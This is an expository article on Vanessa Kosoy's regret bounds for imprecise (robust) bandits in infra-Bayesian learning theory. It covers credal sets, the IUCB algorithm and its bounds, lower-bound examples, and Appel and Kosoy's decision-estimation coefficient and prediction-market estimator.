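# Vanessa Kosoy's regret bounds for imprecise bandits and robust decision-making

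## Learning when the environment is only partly predictable

An imprecise bandit is a mathematical model of an agent that learns by trial and error in an environment it can only partly predict. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, introduced the model in 2024 and has since developed it with Alexander Appel and Vinayak Pathak of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. It belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Kosoy and Appel began publishing in 2020 as part of Kosoy's work on AI alignment. The main results are regret bounds, which are proven upper limits on how much reward an agent can lose by not knowing its environment at the start.

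### Bandits and regret

A multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is a repeated decision problem. In each of N rounds, an agent picks one option, called an "arm", and sees only the outcome of that choice. It therefore has to divide its rounds between arms that have given high rewards and arms it has rarely tried.

In the stochastic setting, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. Regret over N rounds is N times the best arm's expected reward, minus the agent's expected total reward. If the best arm pays 0.7 on average and the agent's expected total over 1,000 rounds is 650, its regret is 700 − 650 = 50. If regret grows more slowly than N, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the agent has in effect learned which arm to pull.

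The standard algorithms achieve low regret through optimism. For example, Upper Confidence Bound takes each arm's average reward so far, adds a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has pulled that arm, and picks the arm with the highest sum. The chosen arm is good if its sum is accurate; otherwise the next few pulls lower the sum, which cannot happen very often. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the known result for K arms and N rounds. Regret is at most about √(KN), up to a logarithmic factor, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles it, and no algorithm can improve on √(KN) by more than a constant factor.

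That bound is useless when there are infinitely many arms, for example when each arm is a dosage or a duration. A useful bound then requires some structure linking the arms. The usual approach is to describe each arm by a list of features and assume that expected reward is a linear function of them. Regret then scales with the number of features.

In the adversarial setting, rewards need not come from fixed distributions and may follow any pattern, including one that responds to the agent's earlier choices. No agent can be sure of getting the best possible reward, so the benchmark is the best fixed arm in hindsight, meaning the single arm that would have yielded the most given the rewards that actually came up. Guarantees are still possible, but again only if there are few arms or if, within each round, reward depends on the arm in some regular way.

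### Why an exact model is too much to ask

Every learner of this kind starts with a hypothesis class, a set of candidate descriptions of the environment. Most guarantees require realizability, the assumption that one of those candidates is exactly right.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an observer who watches a series of coin flips and assumes the coin has an unknown, constant bias. The flips actually come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the four heads, the observer has seen five heads in seven flips, and the usual formula (heads plus one, over flips plus two) puts the chance of another head at two thirds. Eight tails follow. By the end of that run the estimate favours tails, but the next run is all heads. More data never fixes this, because no constant bias fits the pattern.

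An agent in the physical world is in a worse position than the observer of the coin. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that any exact description of the world would need an astronomically large number of states, and that the world involves far more computation than the agent can perform. The agent is also part of that world. It must work with many hypotheses at once, so each has to be simpler than the agent itself, and none can be a perfect model of the agent or of anything that contains it.

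A related difficulty, called the grain-of-truth problem, arises when the environment includes other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe it with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every strategy in the class may itself fall outside it. If Bob plays a strategy outside the class, Alice's assumption about him is false.

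One established approach assumes nothing about the environment and requires only that the learner do nearly as well as the best strategy in some reference class. These guarantees, called agnostic, are hard to obtain outside simple prediction problems, and impossibility proofs exist for bandits with infinitely many reference policies. Kosoy's approach still assumes that some hypothesis is true, but that hypothesis need not describe the environment completely.

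### Credal sets

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified by using a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. In an interview with Filan (2021), host of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of a world that consists of an infinite string of bits. For the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is zero, the credal set contains all distributions under which those bits are certainly zero. The odd-numbered bits can take any values, even in a pattern that no computer could generate.

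Averaging over the set of distributions, as a Bayesian might, gives a single distribution that assigns a definite probability to every odd-numbered bit. Since the agent can only use probabilities it can compute, it ends up certain that the odd-numbered bits follow some computable law. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

The agent ranks actions by their worst-case expected reward, which is the smallest expected reward over the distributions in the credal set. Researchers in imprecise probability, the older field from which Kosoy took these tools, call this number the lower prevision. Requiring the credal set to be convex doesn't change this number, because adding all the mixtures of distributions already in a set leaves the minimum the same.

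The Ellsberg paradox illustrates the rule. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour comes up. People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but value either bet on urn II less than either bet on urn I. No prior can reproduce these preferences. If the chance of red is q, the bets on red and black are worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars. These add up to $100 for each urn, so the bets on urn II cannot both be worth less than those on urn I.

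Now let the chance of red in urn II lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case for a bet on red is a 0.4 chance of red, so the bet is worth $40. The worst case for a bet on black is a 0.6 chance of red, so that bet is also worth $40. Urn I has only the even distribution, so each bet on it is worth $50. Someone who holds both bets on urn II is sure to get $100, and the rule also gives $100 because it applies the same distribution to both bets.

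The minimum is attractive for a learning agent because it is a guarantee that holds whichever distribution in the set governs events. The fact that people bet according to the minimum does not make it wise.

### The imprecise bandit

Kosoy's model puts credal sets where the stochastic bandit has single distributions. It has a set of arms, a set of outcomes, a reward function r(x, y) that the agent knows, and a hypothesis class. A hypothesis H is a map from arms to credal sets, so that H(x) contains the distributions from which the outcome may come when the agent pulls arm x. One hypothesis in the class is true, and the agent does not know which. Kosoy and Pathak set out each round as follows:

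1. The agent picks an arm x.
2. Nature picks a distribution from H(x), where H is the true hypothesis.
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the agent sees it.
4. The agent collects the reward r(x, y).

"Nature" stands for whatever determines the things that the hypothesis leaves open. A policy for nature maps the history of arms and outcomes, together with the arm x that the agent has just picked, to a distribution in H(x). Nature's choice can therefore change over time and depend on everything the agent has done. Kosoy treats this adversary mainly as a metaphor for features of the world that are hard or impossible to model, and only sometimes as a real opponent.

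Write v(x) for the worst-case expected reward of arm x:

v(x) = the minimum, over distributions P in H(x), of the expected value of r(x, y) when y comes from P.

The maximin regret of an agent over N rounds is then

N × (the largest v(x) over all arms) − (the agent's expected total reward),

where nature follows whichever permitted policy makes that total smallest. A regret bound has to hold for every hypothesis in the class, since any of them might be the true one.

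If every H(x) contains just one distribution, nature has nothing to choose and the definition reduces to ordinary stochastic regret. However, Kosoy (2025) notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the journal version of the thesis, that the classical adversarial bandit is not a special case.

The same model is a repeated zero-sum game. In each round, the agent chooses an arm, and nature assigns each arm a distribution from that arm's set. The largest v(x) is the value of the game, the most the agent could secure per round if it knew which distributions nature may use. The agent does not know this and has to infer it from play.

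Nature sees the arm before it replies, which seems unfair in a game where both sides move at once. In matching pennies, where the agent wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ, choosing heads or tails guarantees only −1 against an opponent who moves second, while a fair toss guarantees 0 on average. Kosoy therefore counts every way of randomizing, including the fair toss, as an arm, so that nature sees the odds but not the outcome. The thesis shows that every finite zero-sum game with unknown payoffs fits the framework in this way.

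### What the weaker standard gives up

Suppose arm A's expected reward lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B's between 0.5 and 0.6. The worst cases are 0.4 and 0.5, so the maximin benchmark is B's 0.5 per round, or 500 over 1,000 rounds. Always playing B achieves at least this in expectation, however the expected rewards vary within their ranges. Now suppose A gives 0.9 every round and B gives 0.5. Always playing B still has no maximin regret, but its total reward is 400 less than that of the best fixed arm, A.

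Kosoy accepts this loss in exchange for a weaker assumption. An adversarial guarantee over infinitely many arms requires the reward to vary regularly from arm to arm. A maximin regret guarantee requires this only of the credal sets, within which nature may behave erratically. Hindsight is also a doubtful notion in this model, because nature responds only to the arm the agent pulled, so there is no fact about what reward another arm would have given in that round. In decision problems with states, the hindsight standard can be provably impossible to meet.

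The loss also depends on how rich the hypothesis class is. Appel and Kosoy observe that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. The example could include a second hypothesis, under which A's expected reward lies between 0.85 and 0.9. This hypothesis is also true when A's expected reward is 0.9, and its benchmark is 850. Always playing B has a regret of 350 against that benchmark, so an agent with a good regret bound for the whole class has to discover that A is better. The agent may still fail to exploit favourable behaviour of the environment that no hypothesis in the class describes.

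This approach still needs a form of realizability. A hypothesis that permits every distribution is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible outcome. The class must therefore contain a hypothesis that is both true and informative, which is a much weaker requirement than containing an exact model of the environment.

### A city's traffic lights

Kosoy's main example of a problem that fits neither classical setting is controlling traffic lights. Each day an algorithm sets how long every light stays red and green, then measures the traffic. In the worked example, which Kosoy calls extremely simplistic, two roads lead from a residential neighbourhood, one to the beach and the other to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. An arm consists of four durations, a red and a green one for each of the two crossings. The outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is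 minus the total time drivers spend at red lights. The probability that a driver meets a red light equals the share of time it is red, and a driver who meets one waits half the red period on average. With 30 seconds of red and 30 of green, the average wait at each light is 7.5 seconds.

The average traffic on the crossing road and the average total number of leisure trips are both unknown but constant. The model includes no assumption about how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema, which depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. A hypothesis is therefore a pair of values for the two averages, and its credal set contains every distribution of traffic that matches both. For each setting of the lights, in the worst case all the leisure traffic takes whichever of the beach and cinema roads has the longer average wait.

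A stochastic bandit cannot describe this problem, because the division of trips shifts from day to day. An adversarial bandit fails too, because there are infinitely many settings and two nearly identical ones might bring very different rewards, for example if drivers abruptly change their habits when a red light passes a certain length. Kosoy's theorem nevertheless gives a maximin regret of order √N here, up to logarithmic factors. The city gets a setting that performs nearly as well as the best one does against the worst division of trips, but it may not be the best setting for the conditions that actually occur, such as a rainy summer.

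In Kosoy's other example, a doctor adjusts the doses of several drugs each month for a patient with three symptoms. Two of the symptoms follow known formulas with a few constants specific to the patient, while the third depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. The doctor can learn the constants and guard against the worst case for the third symptom.

### The papers

- August 2020: Kosoy and Appel's first posts on the theory appear, the earliest on the subject in LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index.
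- May 2024: Kosoy completes the master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In the announcement, Kosoy (2024), in *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, explains the word "imprecise" in its title: the bounds hold for the worst hypothesis in the class and involve no prior, so "Bayesian" would mislead.
- June 2025: Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, carries the idea over to prediction, with hypotheses that allow a set of labels instead of a set of distributions. The paper appears at COLT, the main conference on learning theory, in summer 2026.
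- June–July 2025: Appel and Kosoy present their general theory at COLT. They say "robust" where the thesis says "imprecise", and later work follows them.
- July 2025: the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* publishes the abridged version of the thesis.
- October 2026: Kosoy and Pathak take up the question of how much computation such learning needs.

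## Upper and lower bounds for imprecise linear bandits

Kosoy links infinitely many arms by assuming that the unknown quantities enter the credal sets through linear equations, much as they enter the expected reward in an ordinary linear bandit. This model, the imprecise linear bandit, has an explicit algorithm whose maximin regret grows like √N, but the factor multiplying √N can be very large.

### The four assumptions

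An outcome y is a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a bounded convex region Y. If there are only finitely many outcomes, such as the combinations of symptoms a patient may have, each becomes a corner of Y and the points in between represent probabilities. Kosoy measures distances with a norm fitted to Y, under which every outcome has length at most 1. The assumptions are:

1. A hypothesis restricts only the expected outcome. For each arm x there is a set K(x) inside Y, and H(x) contains every distribution whose mean lies in K(x).
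2. K(x) is the part of a flat set that lies inside Y. A flat set is a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, so K(x) is the set of solutions in Y to some linear equations. Credal sets of this kind are called affine.
3. The reward r(x, y) is convex in y and changes no faster than y does: |r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| ≤ ‖y − y′‖.
4. Each hypothesis corresponds to a vector θ in a space of D_Z dimensions, and K(x) consists of the points y in Y with F(x, θ, y) = 0. The known function F returns D_W numbers, so each hypothesis imposes D_W equations. F is bilinear, meaning linear in θ for fixed y and linear in y for fixed θ. The equations must be independent and must have a solution in Y for every arm.

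The restriction to expected outcomes is milder than it looks, because a modeller who cares about the variance of the reward can add the squared reward to the outcome as an extra coordinate. A condition on the mean of the extended outcome can then constrain the variance. Because of convexity, nature cannot lower the expected reward by spreading outcomes around a mean, so the worst-case expected reward v(x) is the smallest r(x, y) over y in K(x). Kosoy's only stated reason for using affine sets is that they make an upper bound much easier to derive.

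In the traffic-light example, each of the two unknown averages gives one equation, so D_W = 2. The vector θ holds the two averages and a fixed 1, which bilinearity requires, so D_Z = 3.

Ordinary linear bandits are the special case where the outcome y is the reward itself, a number between −1 and 1, and the single equation is y = θ·x, where x is the arm's list of features. K(x) is then one point, so nature can choose how the reward varies around its mean but not the mean itself.

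### The algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), applies optimism to whole hypotheses. It keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, which at the start is the entire class, and then works in cycles:

1. For every hypothesis in the confidence set, find the arm with the highest worst-case expected reward. Select the hypothesis for which this reward is highest.
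2. Pull that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly, keeping the average ȳ of the outcomes.
3. After each pull, find the vectors z that fit the average exactly, so that F(x, z, ȳ) = 0. Because F is linear in z, they form a flat set V. Let ρ be the distance from V to the farthest hypothesis in the confidence set, and τ the number of pulls in this cycle.
4. End the cycle as soon as ρ√τ reaches 2(D_Z + 1)η, where η is a safety margin fixed in advance. Discard every hypothesis farther than η/√τ from V and begin a new cycle.

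An average of τ outcomes typically differs from its expected value by an amount on the order of 1/√τ. If η is large enough, discarding only the hypotheses beyond η/√τ therefore keeps the true one with high probability. The stopping rule makes the agent wait until discarding hypotheses will greatly reduce their maximum distance from V. With D_Z = 10, the new maximum is at most 1/22 of the previous one.

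A cycle might never end, but this does no harm. If the average outcome keeps satisfying the equations of the optimistic hypothesis, the agent earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees. This is at least what the true hypothesis guarantees, because the true hypothesis was also available for selection. IUCB can therefore achieve low regret without ever identifying the true hypothesis.

### Why few cuts suffice

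The proof tracks the volume of the confidence set's convex hull. Suppose a convex body in D dimensions is cut down to the points whose distance from a flat slice through the space is at most 1/(D + 1) times the body's greatest distance from that slice. Kosoy proves that this removes at least 1/e² of the volume, about 13.5%, whatever the body's shape. Each cut this deep therefore shrinks the hull's volume by at least a constant factor.

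As the volume falls, the set soon becomes very thin in some direction. Once the thickness is about 1/√N, the remaining uncertainty in that direction adds at most about √N to the regret over N rounds, up to factors that depend on the dimension and S. The analysis then drops that direction and repeats the argument in one dimension fewer. There are at most D_Z such stages, and each takes a number of cuts proportional to D_Z times a logarithm, so the total is at most about D_Z² cuts, up to logarithmic factors. For D_Z = 10, R = 12 and a million rounds, the formula gives a bound of about 8,000 deep cuts.

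A cycle of τ rounds has regret at most about τρ/S. Just before the cycle ends, ρ is still below 2(D_Z + 1)η/√τ, so this regret is at most about ηD_Z√τ/S. If M cycles share N rounds, their values of √τ add up to at most √(MN), which is about D_Z√N when M is about D_Z². The total regret is therefore at most about ηD_Z²√N/S. The proof requires η to be about R × D_W^(5/6), up to a logarithmic factor.

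### The main bound

For every hypothesis in the class and every policy of nature, the expected regret of IUCB is at most of order

R × S⁻¹ × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N,

up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term that grows only logarithmically with N. The number of arms is absent because IUCB pulls only arms that are best under some hypothesis. The odd exponent 5/6 comes from a general theorem about norms that Kosoy uses to check the D_W equations one at a time. Kosoy does not know whether regret really has to depend on D_W at all.

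Average regret can be low even when there is a small chance of a very bad run. The journal version therefore adds a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ against every policy of nature. It has the same form as the bound on average regret, except that the multiplier also includes the range of the rewards and √N becomes √(N ln(1/δ)). Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% raises the bound by a factor of only about 1.4.

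In the thesis, Kosoy also proves a bound that grows with ln N instead of √N when there is a positive gap, roughly a fixed margin between the best arm and the other candidates. As the number of rounds N increases from a thousand to a million, √N grows about 32-fold while ln N only doubles. Such a gap can exist when only finitely many arms are ever best, but it is unlikely when good arms vary continuously, as light durations do.

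### What S and R measure

To picture the sine S, let the outcome space be a disc and a hypothesis be a straight line crossing it. The permitted expected outcomes are the points of the line inside the disc. Each point of the line outside the disc has a distance to the disc and a distance to the permitted segment. The sine of the line relative to the disc is the smallest ratio of the first distance to the second, and S is the smallest sine over all arms and hypotheses.

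A line through the centre leaves the disc at a right angle, so its sine is 1. A line that only clips the edge runs almost parallel to it, and a point can move far along the line while staying close to the disc. In a disc of radius 1, the sine is 0.8 for a line passing 0.6 from the centre, about 0.14 for a line passing 0.99 from the centre, and zero for a tangent.

The angle matters because the agent needs to know whether the average outcome is close to the permitted segment, where the rewards are guaranteed, but can check only whether it nearly satisfies the equations. When the line meets the edge at a shallow angle, a point can nearly satisfy the equations and still be far from the segment. The distance to the segment can exceed the distance to the line by a factor of up to 1 + 1/S, and this factor carries over to the regret bound.

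Fixing a conditional probability gives S = 1, the best possible value. With finitely many outcomes, the points outside the outcome space are lists of numbers that add up to 1 but include negative ones. Suppose the hypothesis is that B has probability 1/2 given A, and take these numbers:

- A with B: 0.3
- A without B: 0.3
- C without A: 0.6
- neither A nor C: −0.2

The smallest change that gives a genuine distribution is to raise −0.2 to zero and remove 0.2 elsewhere. Taking all of it from the 0.6 leaves the two numbers for A equal, so the new list still satisfies the hypothesis. Kosoy proves that when a hypothesis fixes a single conditional probability, one of the smallest changes always preserves it. The nearest permitted distribution is therefore as close as the nearest distribution of any kind, and the ratio is 1. When a hypothesis fixes the separate probabilities of n logically independent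 events, the guarantee is only S ≥ 1/n.

The size parameter R is the largest norm of any hypothesis vector θ. This norm measures how much the values of the equations change when the outcome changes, relative to the arm and hypothesis for which they change least. R is therefore large when the same numerical error in the equations is trivial for one arm or hypothesis and serious for another. When there is one equation and θ has as many dimensions as the space containing the outcomes, a suitable rescaling keeps R below the largest condition number of the matrices involved, which measures how unevenly a matrix stretches different directions. If each hypothesis instead fixes the expected outcome exactly, as a linear function of θ plus a constant, R is at most 2.

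### The three-symptom patient

The doctor's problem shows how the parameters combine. The symptoms are A, B and C, and B is the unpredictable one. At doses x, the probability of A is f(x) + θg(x), where f and g are functions known from earlier studies and θ is specific to the patient. The probability of C has the same form, with a separate pair of functions and a separate constant for each of the four combinations of A and B.

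There are thus five unknown constants. Each needs two dimensions, one for the constant and one for its accompanying fixed 1, so D_Z = 10. Each also gives one equation, so D_W = 5. The hypothesis is a sequence of conditional probabilities, with A first, then B, then C given both. Kosoy proves that the sine of such a sequence is at least the smallest sine among its steps, which here gives S = 1. A companion result bounds R by twice the number of steps times the largest R of any step, or 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

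The following arithmetic is not from the paper. The leading factor is 12 × 1 × 10² × 5^(5/6), or about 4,600. If rewards span one unit, regret over N rounds cannot exceed N, so a bound of 4,600√N is informative only after about 21 million rounds, or 1.75 million years at one round a month. The theorem's explicit constants and logarithms raise the factor by several hundred or more, even if its one unspecified constant is only 1.

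IUCB might do far better on a real patient, since the figure is a worst-case upper bound. The thesis has a sharper bound for finite outcome sets, which would apply here. The theorem is evidence that regret per round eventually vanishes at a rate of 1/√N, but it gives a doctor no usable guarantee.

### How much of the bound is necessary

The √N cannot be improved in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require it. Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade showed in 2008 that their best possible regret with D features is about D√N, up to logarithms. To see roughly why regret must be at least this large, suppose each feature raises or lowers the expected reward by about 1/√N, and the agent does not know which. Noise in an average over N rounds is about as large, so the agent cannot reliably tell the helpful settings from the harmful ones. It chooses the wrong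 setting for a fixed share of the features, and so loses about D/√N per round and D√N in total.

In this special case S = 1, R ≤ 2 and D_W = 1, so IUCB's bound is of order D²√N. With ten features, this is ten times the optimal rate, so the bound guarantees the same average regret only after a hundred times as many rounds. Appel and Kosoy later used a different method to reduce the factor D_Z² to D_Z for robust linear bandits.

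The thesis also contains lower bounds, which show that no power-law bound, meaning a constant times N to some power below 1, can hold across all these bandits unless the constant depends on both S and R. The difficulty is closely related to inequalities. A hypothesis such as "the expected reward of this arm is at least 0.3" describes a half-space instead of a flat set, and the thesis finds that low-dimensional families of half-spaces have no uniform power-law bound.

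The examples below are simpler than formal lower-bound proofs and are not Kosoy's own constructions, but they show what goes wrong. Let the arms be the points of a circle, one of which is the unknown direction θ. Under the hypothesis, the expected reward of arm x is at least a floor, which is a linear function of x. The floor equals 1 at θ, falls to zero one degree to either side, and is negative everywhere else. Suppose the reward is zero wherever the floor is negative. An agent that misses the two-degree arc around θ sees a zero and learns only that θ is not within a degree of that arm. The circle holds 180 such arcs without overlap, so after 90 rounds the agent has at best about an even chance of having found the right one. Until then it loses a full unit of reward per round. Narrowing the arc can make the search arbitrarily long, but the hypotheses still need only three dimensions, so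 a bound that depends on dimension alone must fail.

An equation with a small sine can imitate this inequality. Add to the outcome a second measurement s, which lies between 0 and 1, and let the hypothesis be

expected reward = floor + M × (expected value of s),

where M is a billion. Since s is never negative, the expected reward cannot fall below the floor, so the worst case is the same as before. In principle s reveals the floor. But the floor never goes below about −13,000, so nature can satisfy the equation on every losing arm by making s equal to 1 with a probability of at most about 1 in 75,000, and otherwise 0. An agent searching the circle for 90 rounds will almost certainly see nothing but zeros. In the plane of reward and s, the hypothesis is a line almost parallel to the edge where s = 0, and its sine is roughly 1/M. The dimensions remain small and R stays close to 1, so only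 the factor S⁻¹ can account for the length of the search.

A large R can cause the same trouble even when every hypothesis fixes the expected reward exactly, so that S = 1. On the same circle, let the reward be 0 or 1, with an expected value y that satisfies

(δ + 1 − θ·x) × y = δ

for some small δ. This equation is bilinear once θ and y each have a constant coordinate. At x = θ it gives y = 1, but y drops steeply on both sides. With δ = 0.0002, an arm chosen in ignorance of θ pays out about once in 100 pulls on average, so an agent has at least an even chance of seeing no reward in its first 50 rounds. The left side of the equation multiplies y by 0.0002 at the best arm and by about 2 at the opposite point of the circle, which makes R about 10,000. Reducing δ lengthens the search and increases R, while S and both dimensions stay the same.

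## General criteria for what can be learned

IUCB works only when linear equations define the credal sets. A general theory would determine how fast regret must grow for any hypothesis class. Dylan Foster and colleagues proposed such a theory for ordinary hypotheses in 2021, based on a number they called the decision-estimation coefficient. Appel and Kosoy extended this theory to credal sets.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

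The coefficient measures how much earning reward conflicts with gathering information. Suppose an agent holds beliefs B, a predicted distribution of outcomes for every arm, and picks arms at random with probabilities p. Some hypotheses predict nearly the same outcomes as B on the arms the agent pulls often, so its observations barely distinguish them from B. If one of these hypotheses is true and its best arm is one the agent rarely pulls, the agent loses reward without finding out. The coefficient is the largest such loss when the agent chooses p to minimize it.

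In the version of Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, this is

min over p, max over H, of the average of v\*(H) − v(H, x), subject to the average of d²(B(x), H(x)) being at most ε².

The averages are over arms x picked according to p. The expected reward of arm x under hypothesis H is v(H, x), and v\*(H) is the largest v(H, x) over all arms. The Hellinger distance d is 0 for identical distributions and, in Appel and Kosoy's scaling, 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For two nearly fair coins, d² is about half the squared difference between their chances of heads.

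The coefficient can be estimated for the ordinary bandit with K arms. Let B give every arm a 1/2 chance of a reward of 1, and let each hypothesis raise that chance to 1/2 + Δ for a single arm. An agent that pulls all arms equally often tries the special arm one time in K, so the average squared distance is about Δ²/(2K). The constraint then allows Δ up to ε√(2K), which is roughly the coefficient. With ε = 1/√N, losing that much in each of N rounds gives a total loss of √(2KN), which matches the known √(KN) rate up to a constant.

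Foster and colleagues proved that this works for every class. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is at least N times the coefficient at ε = 1/√N and at most N times the coefficient at ε = √(E/N). Here E is the total estimation error, which for a finite class is at most the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The two bounds differ only because of E. The theory assumes strict realizability, with one exact distribution for each arm.

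### Changes for credal sets

A credal set can contain the agent's predicted distribution along with many others, so an ordinary distance no longer measures disagreement. Appel and Kosoy use a one-directional distance between sets of distributions:

d(P → Q) = the largest distance from any distribution in P to the nearest distribution in Q.

The distance from P to Q is zero whenever Q contains P. Suppose the agent believes that an arm pays out with probability exactly 0.8. The distance from that belief to the hypothesis "at least 0.7" is zero, because any data that fit the belief also fit the hypothesis. The distance to "at least 0.9" is positive.

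The guarantee v\*(H) is now the best worst-case expected reward, but the agent's actual reward depends on nature's current choice, which the agent doesn't know. Appel and Kosoy therefore also change the loss, replacing v(H, x) with b(x), the expected reward of arm x under the agent's current beliefs.

They also soften the cutoff at ε, because with a strict one they could prove nothing about hypotheses just beyond it. In their "fuzzy" coefficient, the maximum is over weights w on the hypotheses, which may add up to at most 1:

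min over p, max over w, of the sum of w(H) p(x) [v\*(H) − b(x)], subject to the sum of w(H) p(x) d²(B(x) → H(x)) being at most ε².

Both sums run over all hypotheses and arms. A hypothesis at an average squared distance of 2ε² can have a weight of at most 1/2, so at most half of its regret counts. The coefficient of a class is the coefficient for the least favourable beliefs B.

In the search on a circle, only a two-degree arc around an unknown direction guarantees any reward. However the agent spreads its pulls, some arc gets at most 1 in 180 of them. If B predicts zero reward everywhere, a rough calculation then gives an average squared distance of at most 1/360 for some hypothesis. The coefficient therefore stays at 1, the full reward, until ε falls below about 0.05, which takes a few hundred rounds.

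### From estimates to decisions

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is a variant of one by Foster and colleagues called E2D, for "estimations to decisions". In each round:

1. An estimator turns the history into beliefs B.
2. The agent computes the probabilities p that achieve the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient, using only the hypotheses it has not discarded.
3. It draws an arm from p and observes the outcome.
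4. It adds up each hypothesis's average squared distance from the beliefs over all rounds so far, and discards the hypothesis if the total exceeds a limit β.

The estimator needs two guarantees, each of which may fail with probability at most δ. For any true hypothesis, the total in step 4 must stay within β. And the rewards that the beliefs predict may exceed the real expected rewards by at most α in total. With ε = √(β/N), the regret of E2D is then at most

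2N × (fuzzy coefficient at ε) + α + 2Nδ.

The proof splits each round's regret into two parts. The first is the excess of predicted over real reward, which adds up to at most α over all rounds. The second is the gap between the guarantee and the predicted reward. If the true hypothesis is within ε of the beliefs, this gap is at most the coefficient. If it is farther away, at a squared distance of k times ε², the hypothesis can still have weight 1/k, so the gap is at most k times the coefficient. The squared distances add up to at most β = Nε², so the values of k add up to at most N. The rounds within ε and the rounds farther away therefore each contribute a total of at most N times the coefficient.

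Over-optimism must be limited separately because accurate predictions can still be over-optimistic. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm that always yields 0.8, while the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is perfectly accurate by the one-directional distance because 0.9 is also at least 0.7, but it is 0.1 too high in every round. If hypotheses were single distributions, this error could not persist, because accurate predictions would have to approach 0.8.

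### A market with a pessimist

The estimator, RUE ("robust universal estimator"), treats beliefs as the odds in a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor, and one more bettor, the pessimist, bets that rewards will fall short of the market's prediction. Another bettor, with uniform predictions, is included only to prevent division by zero. Total wealth is 1. The pessimist starts with almost half, and the hypotheses' bettors share the other half equally.

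For each arm, RUE picks the odds that minimize a sum of terms, each weighted by a bettor's wealth. Each hypothesis contributes twice its squared distance from the odds, and the pessimist contributes a small multiple of the expected reward. The odds are therefore closer to wealthier hypotheses and slightly favor low rewards. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another leaves the sum unchanged, so the bettors' gains and losses cancel exactly, whichever outcome occurs.

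Because total wealth is fixed, no bettor can profit forever. Suppose the betting odds imply a 50% chance of a payout, while one hypothesis puts the chance at 80% or more. RUE's formula multiplies the wealth of that hypothesis's bettor by about 1.32 after a payout and 0.68 otherwise, which is a fair bet at 50%. If the real chance is 80%, the bettor's wealth grows by 19% per round on average. In a class of 1,000 hypotheses, the bettor starts with 1/2,000 of the total wealth and would typically own all of it after about 50 rounds if the odds stayed at 50%, so the odds have to move before then.

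This reasoning gives β = ln(2k/δ) for k hypotheses, regardless of the number of rounds. When k = 1,000 and δ = 1%, β is about 12. The pessimist's limited wealth similarly keeps α to order √N. With δ = 1% and 10,000 rounds, α is about 470, whereas predicting 0.9 every round for an arm that yields a reward of 0.8 would produce an excess of 1,000.

For an infinite class with finitely many outcomes, Appel and Kosoy pick finitely many hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within a small distance of one of them. They then enlarge the credal sets of these hypotheses by that distance, so that if any hypothesis in the class is true, at least one enlarged hypothesis is too. If the class has finite dimension, β grows only like the dimension times ln N.

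The market idea comes partly from Garrabrant induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Its probabilities are market prices that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit without limit. Appel and Kosoy see their result as tightly connecting Garrabrant induction with infra-Bayesianism, since E2D forms its beliefs in a similar way and then acts on them by infra-Bayesian standards. RUE differs from Garrabrant induction in that its bettors come from a fixed class and bet on observations rather than logical statements, and its market sets odds only at the start of each episode. Appel and Kosoy think that a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty requires metacognition, which is an agent's reasoning about its own reasoning.

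### Where the bounds part

The upper and lower bounds on regret do not meet. Ignoring the cost of estimation, they grow as follows:

| Fuzzy coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | N^(1/2) | none from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | N^(3/4) | N^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | N^(5/6) | N^(3/4) |

In the middle row, a million rounds give about 32,000 for the upper bound and 1,000 for the lower. The gap comes from the lower bound's proof, where nature hides the truth from the agent by imitating the beliefs B as closely as the credal sets allow under each hypothesis. The imitation is imperfect, so the agent gathers clues over the N rounds. To keep these clues from outweighing the regret, the proof has to evaluate the coefficient at a much smaller ε, about 1/N in the middle row instead of 1/√N. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues for single distributions avoids this loss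 of tightness.

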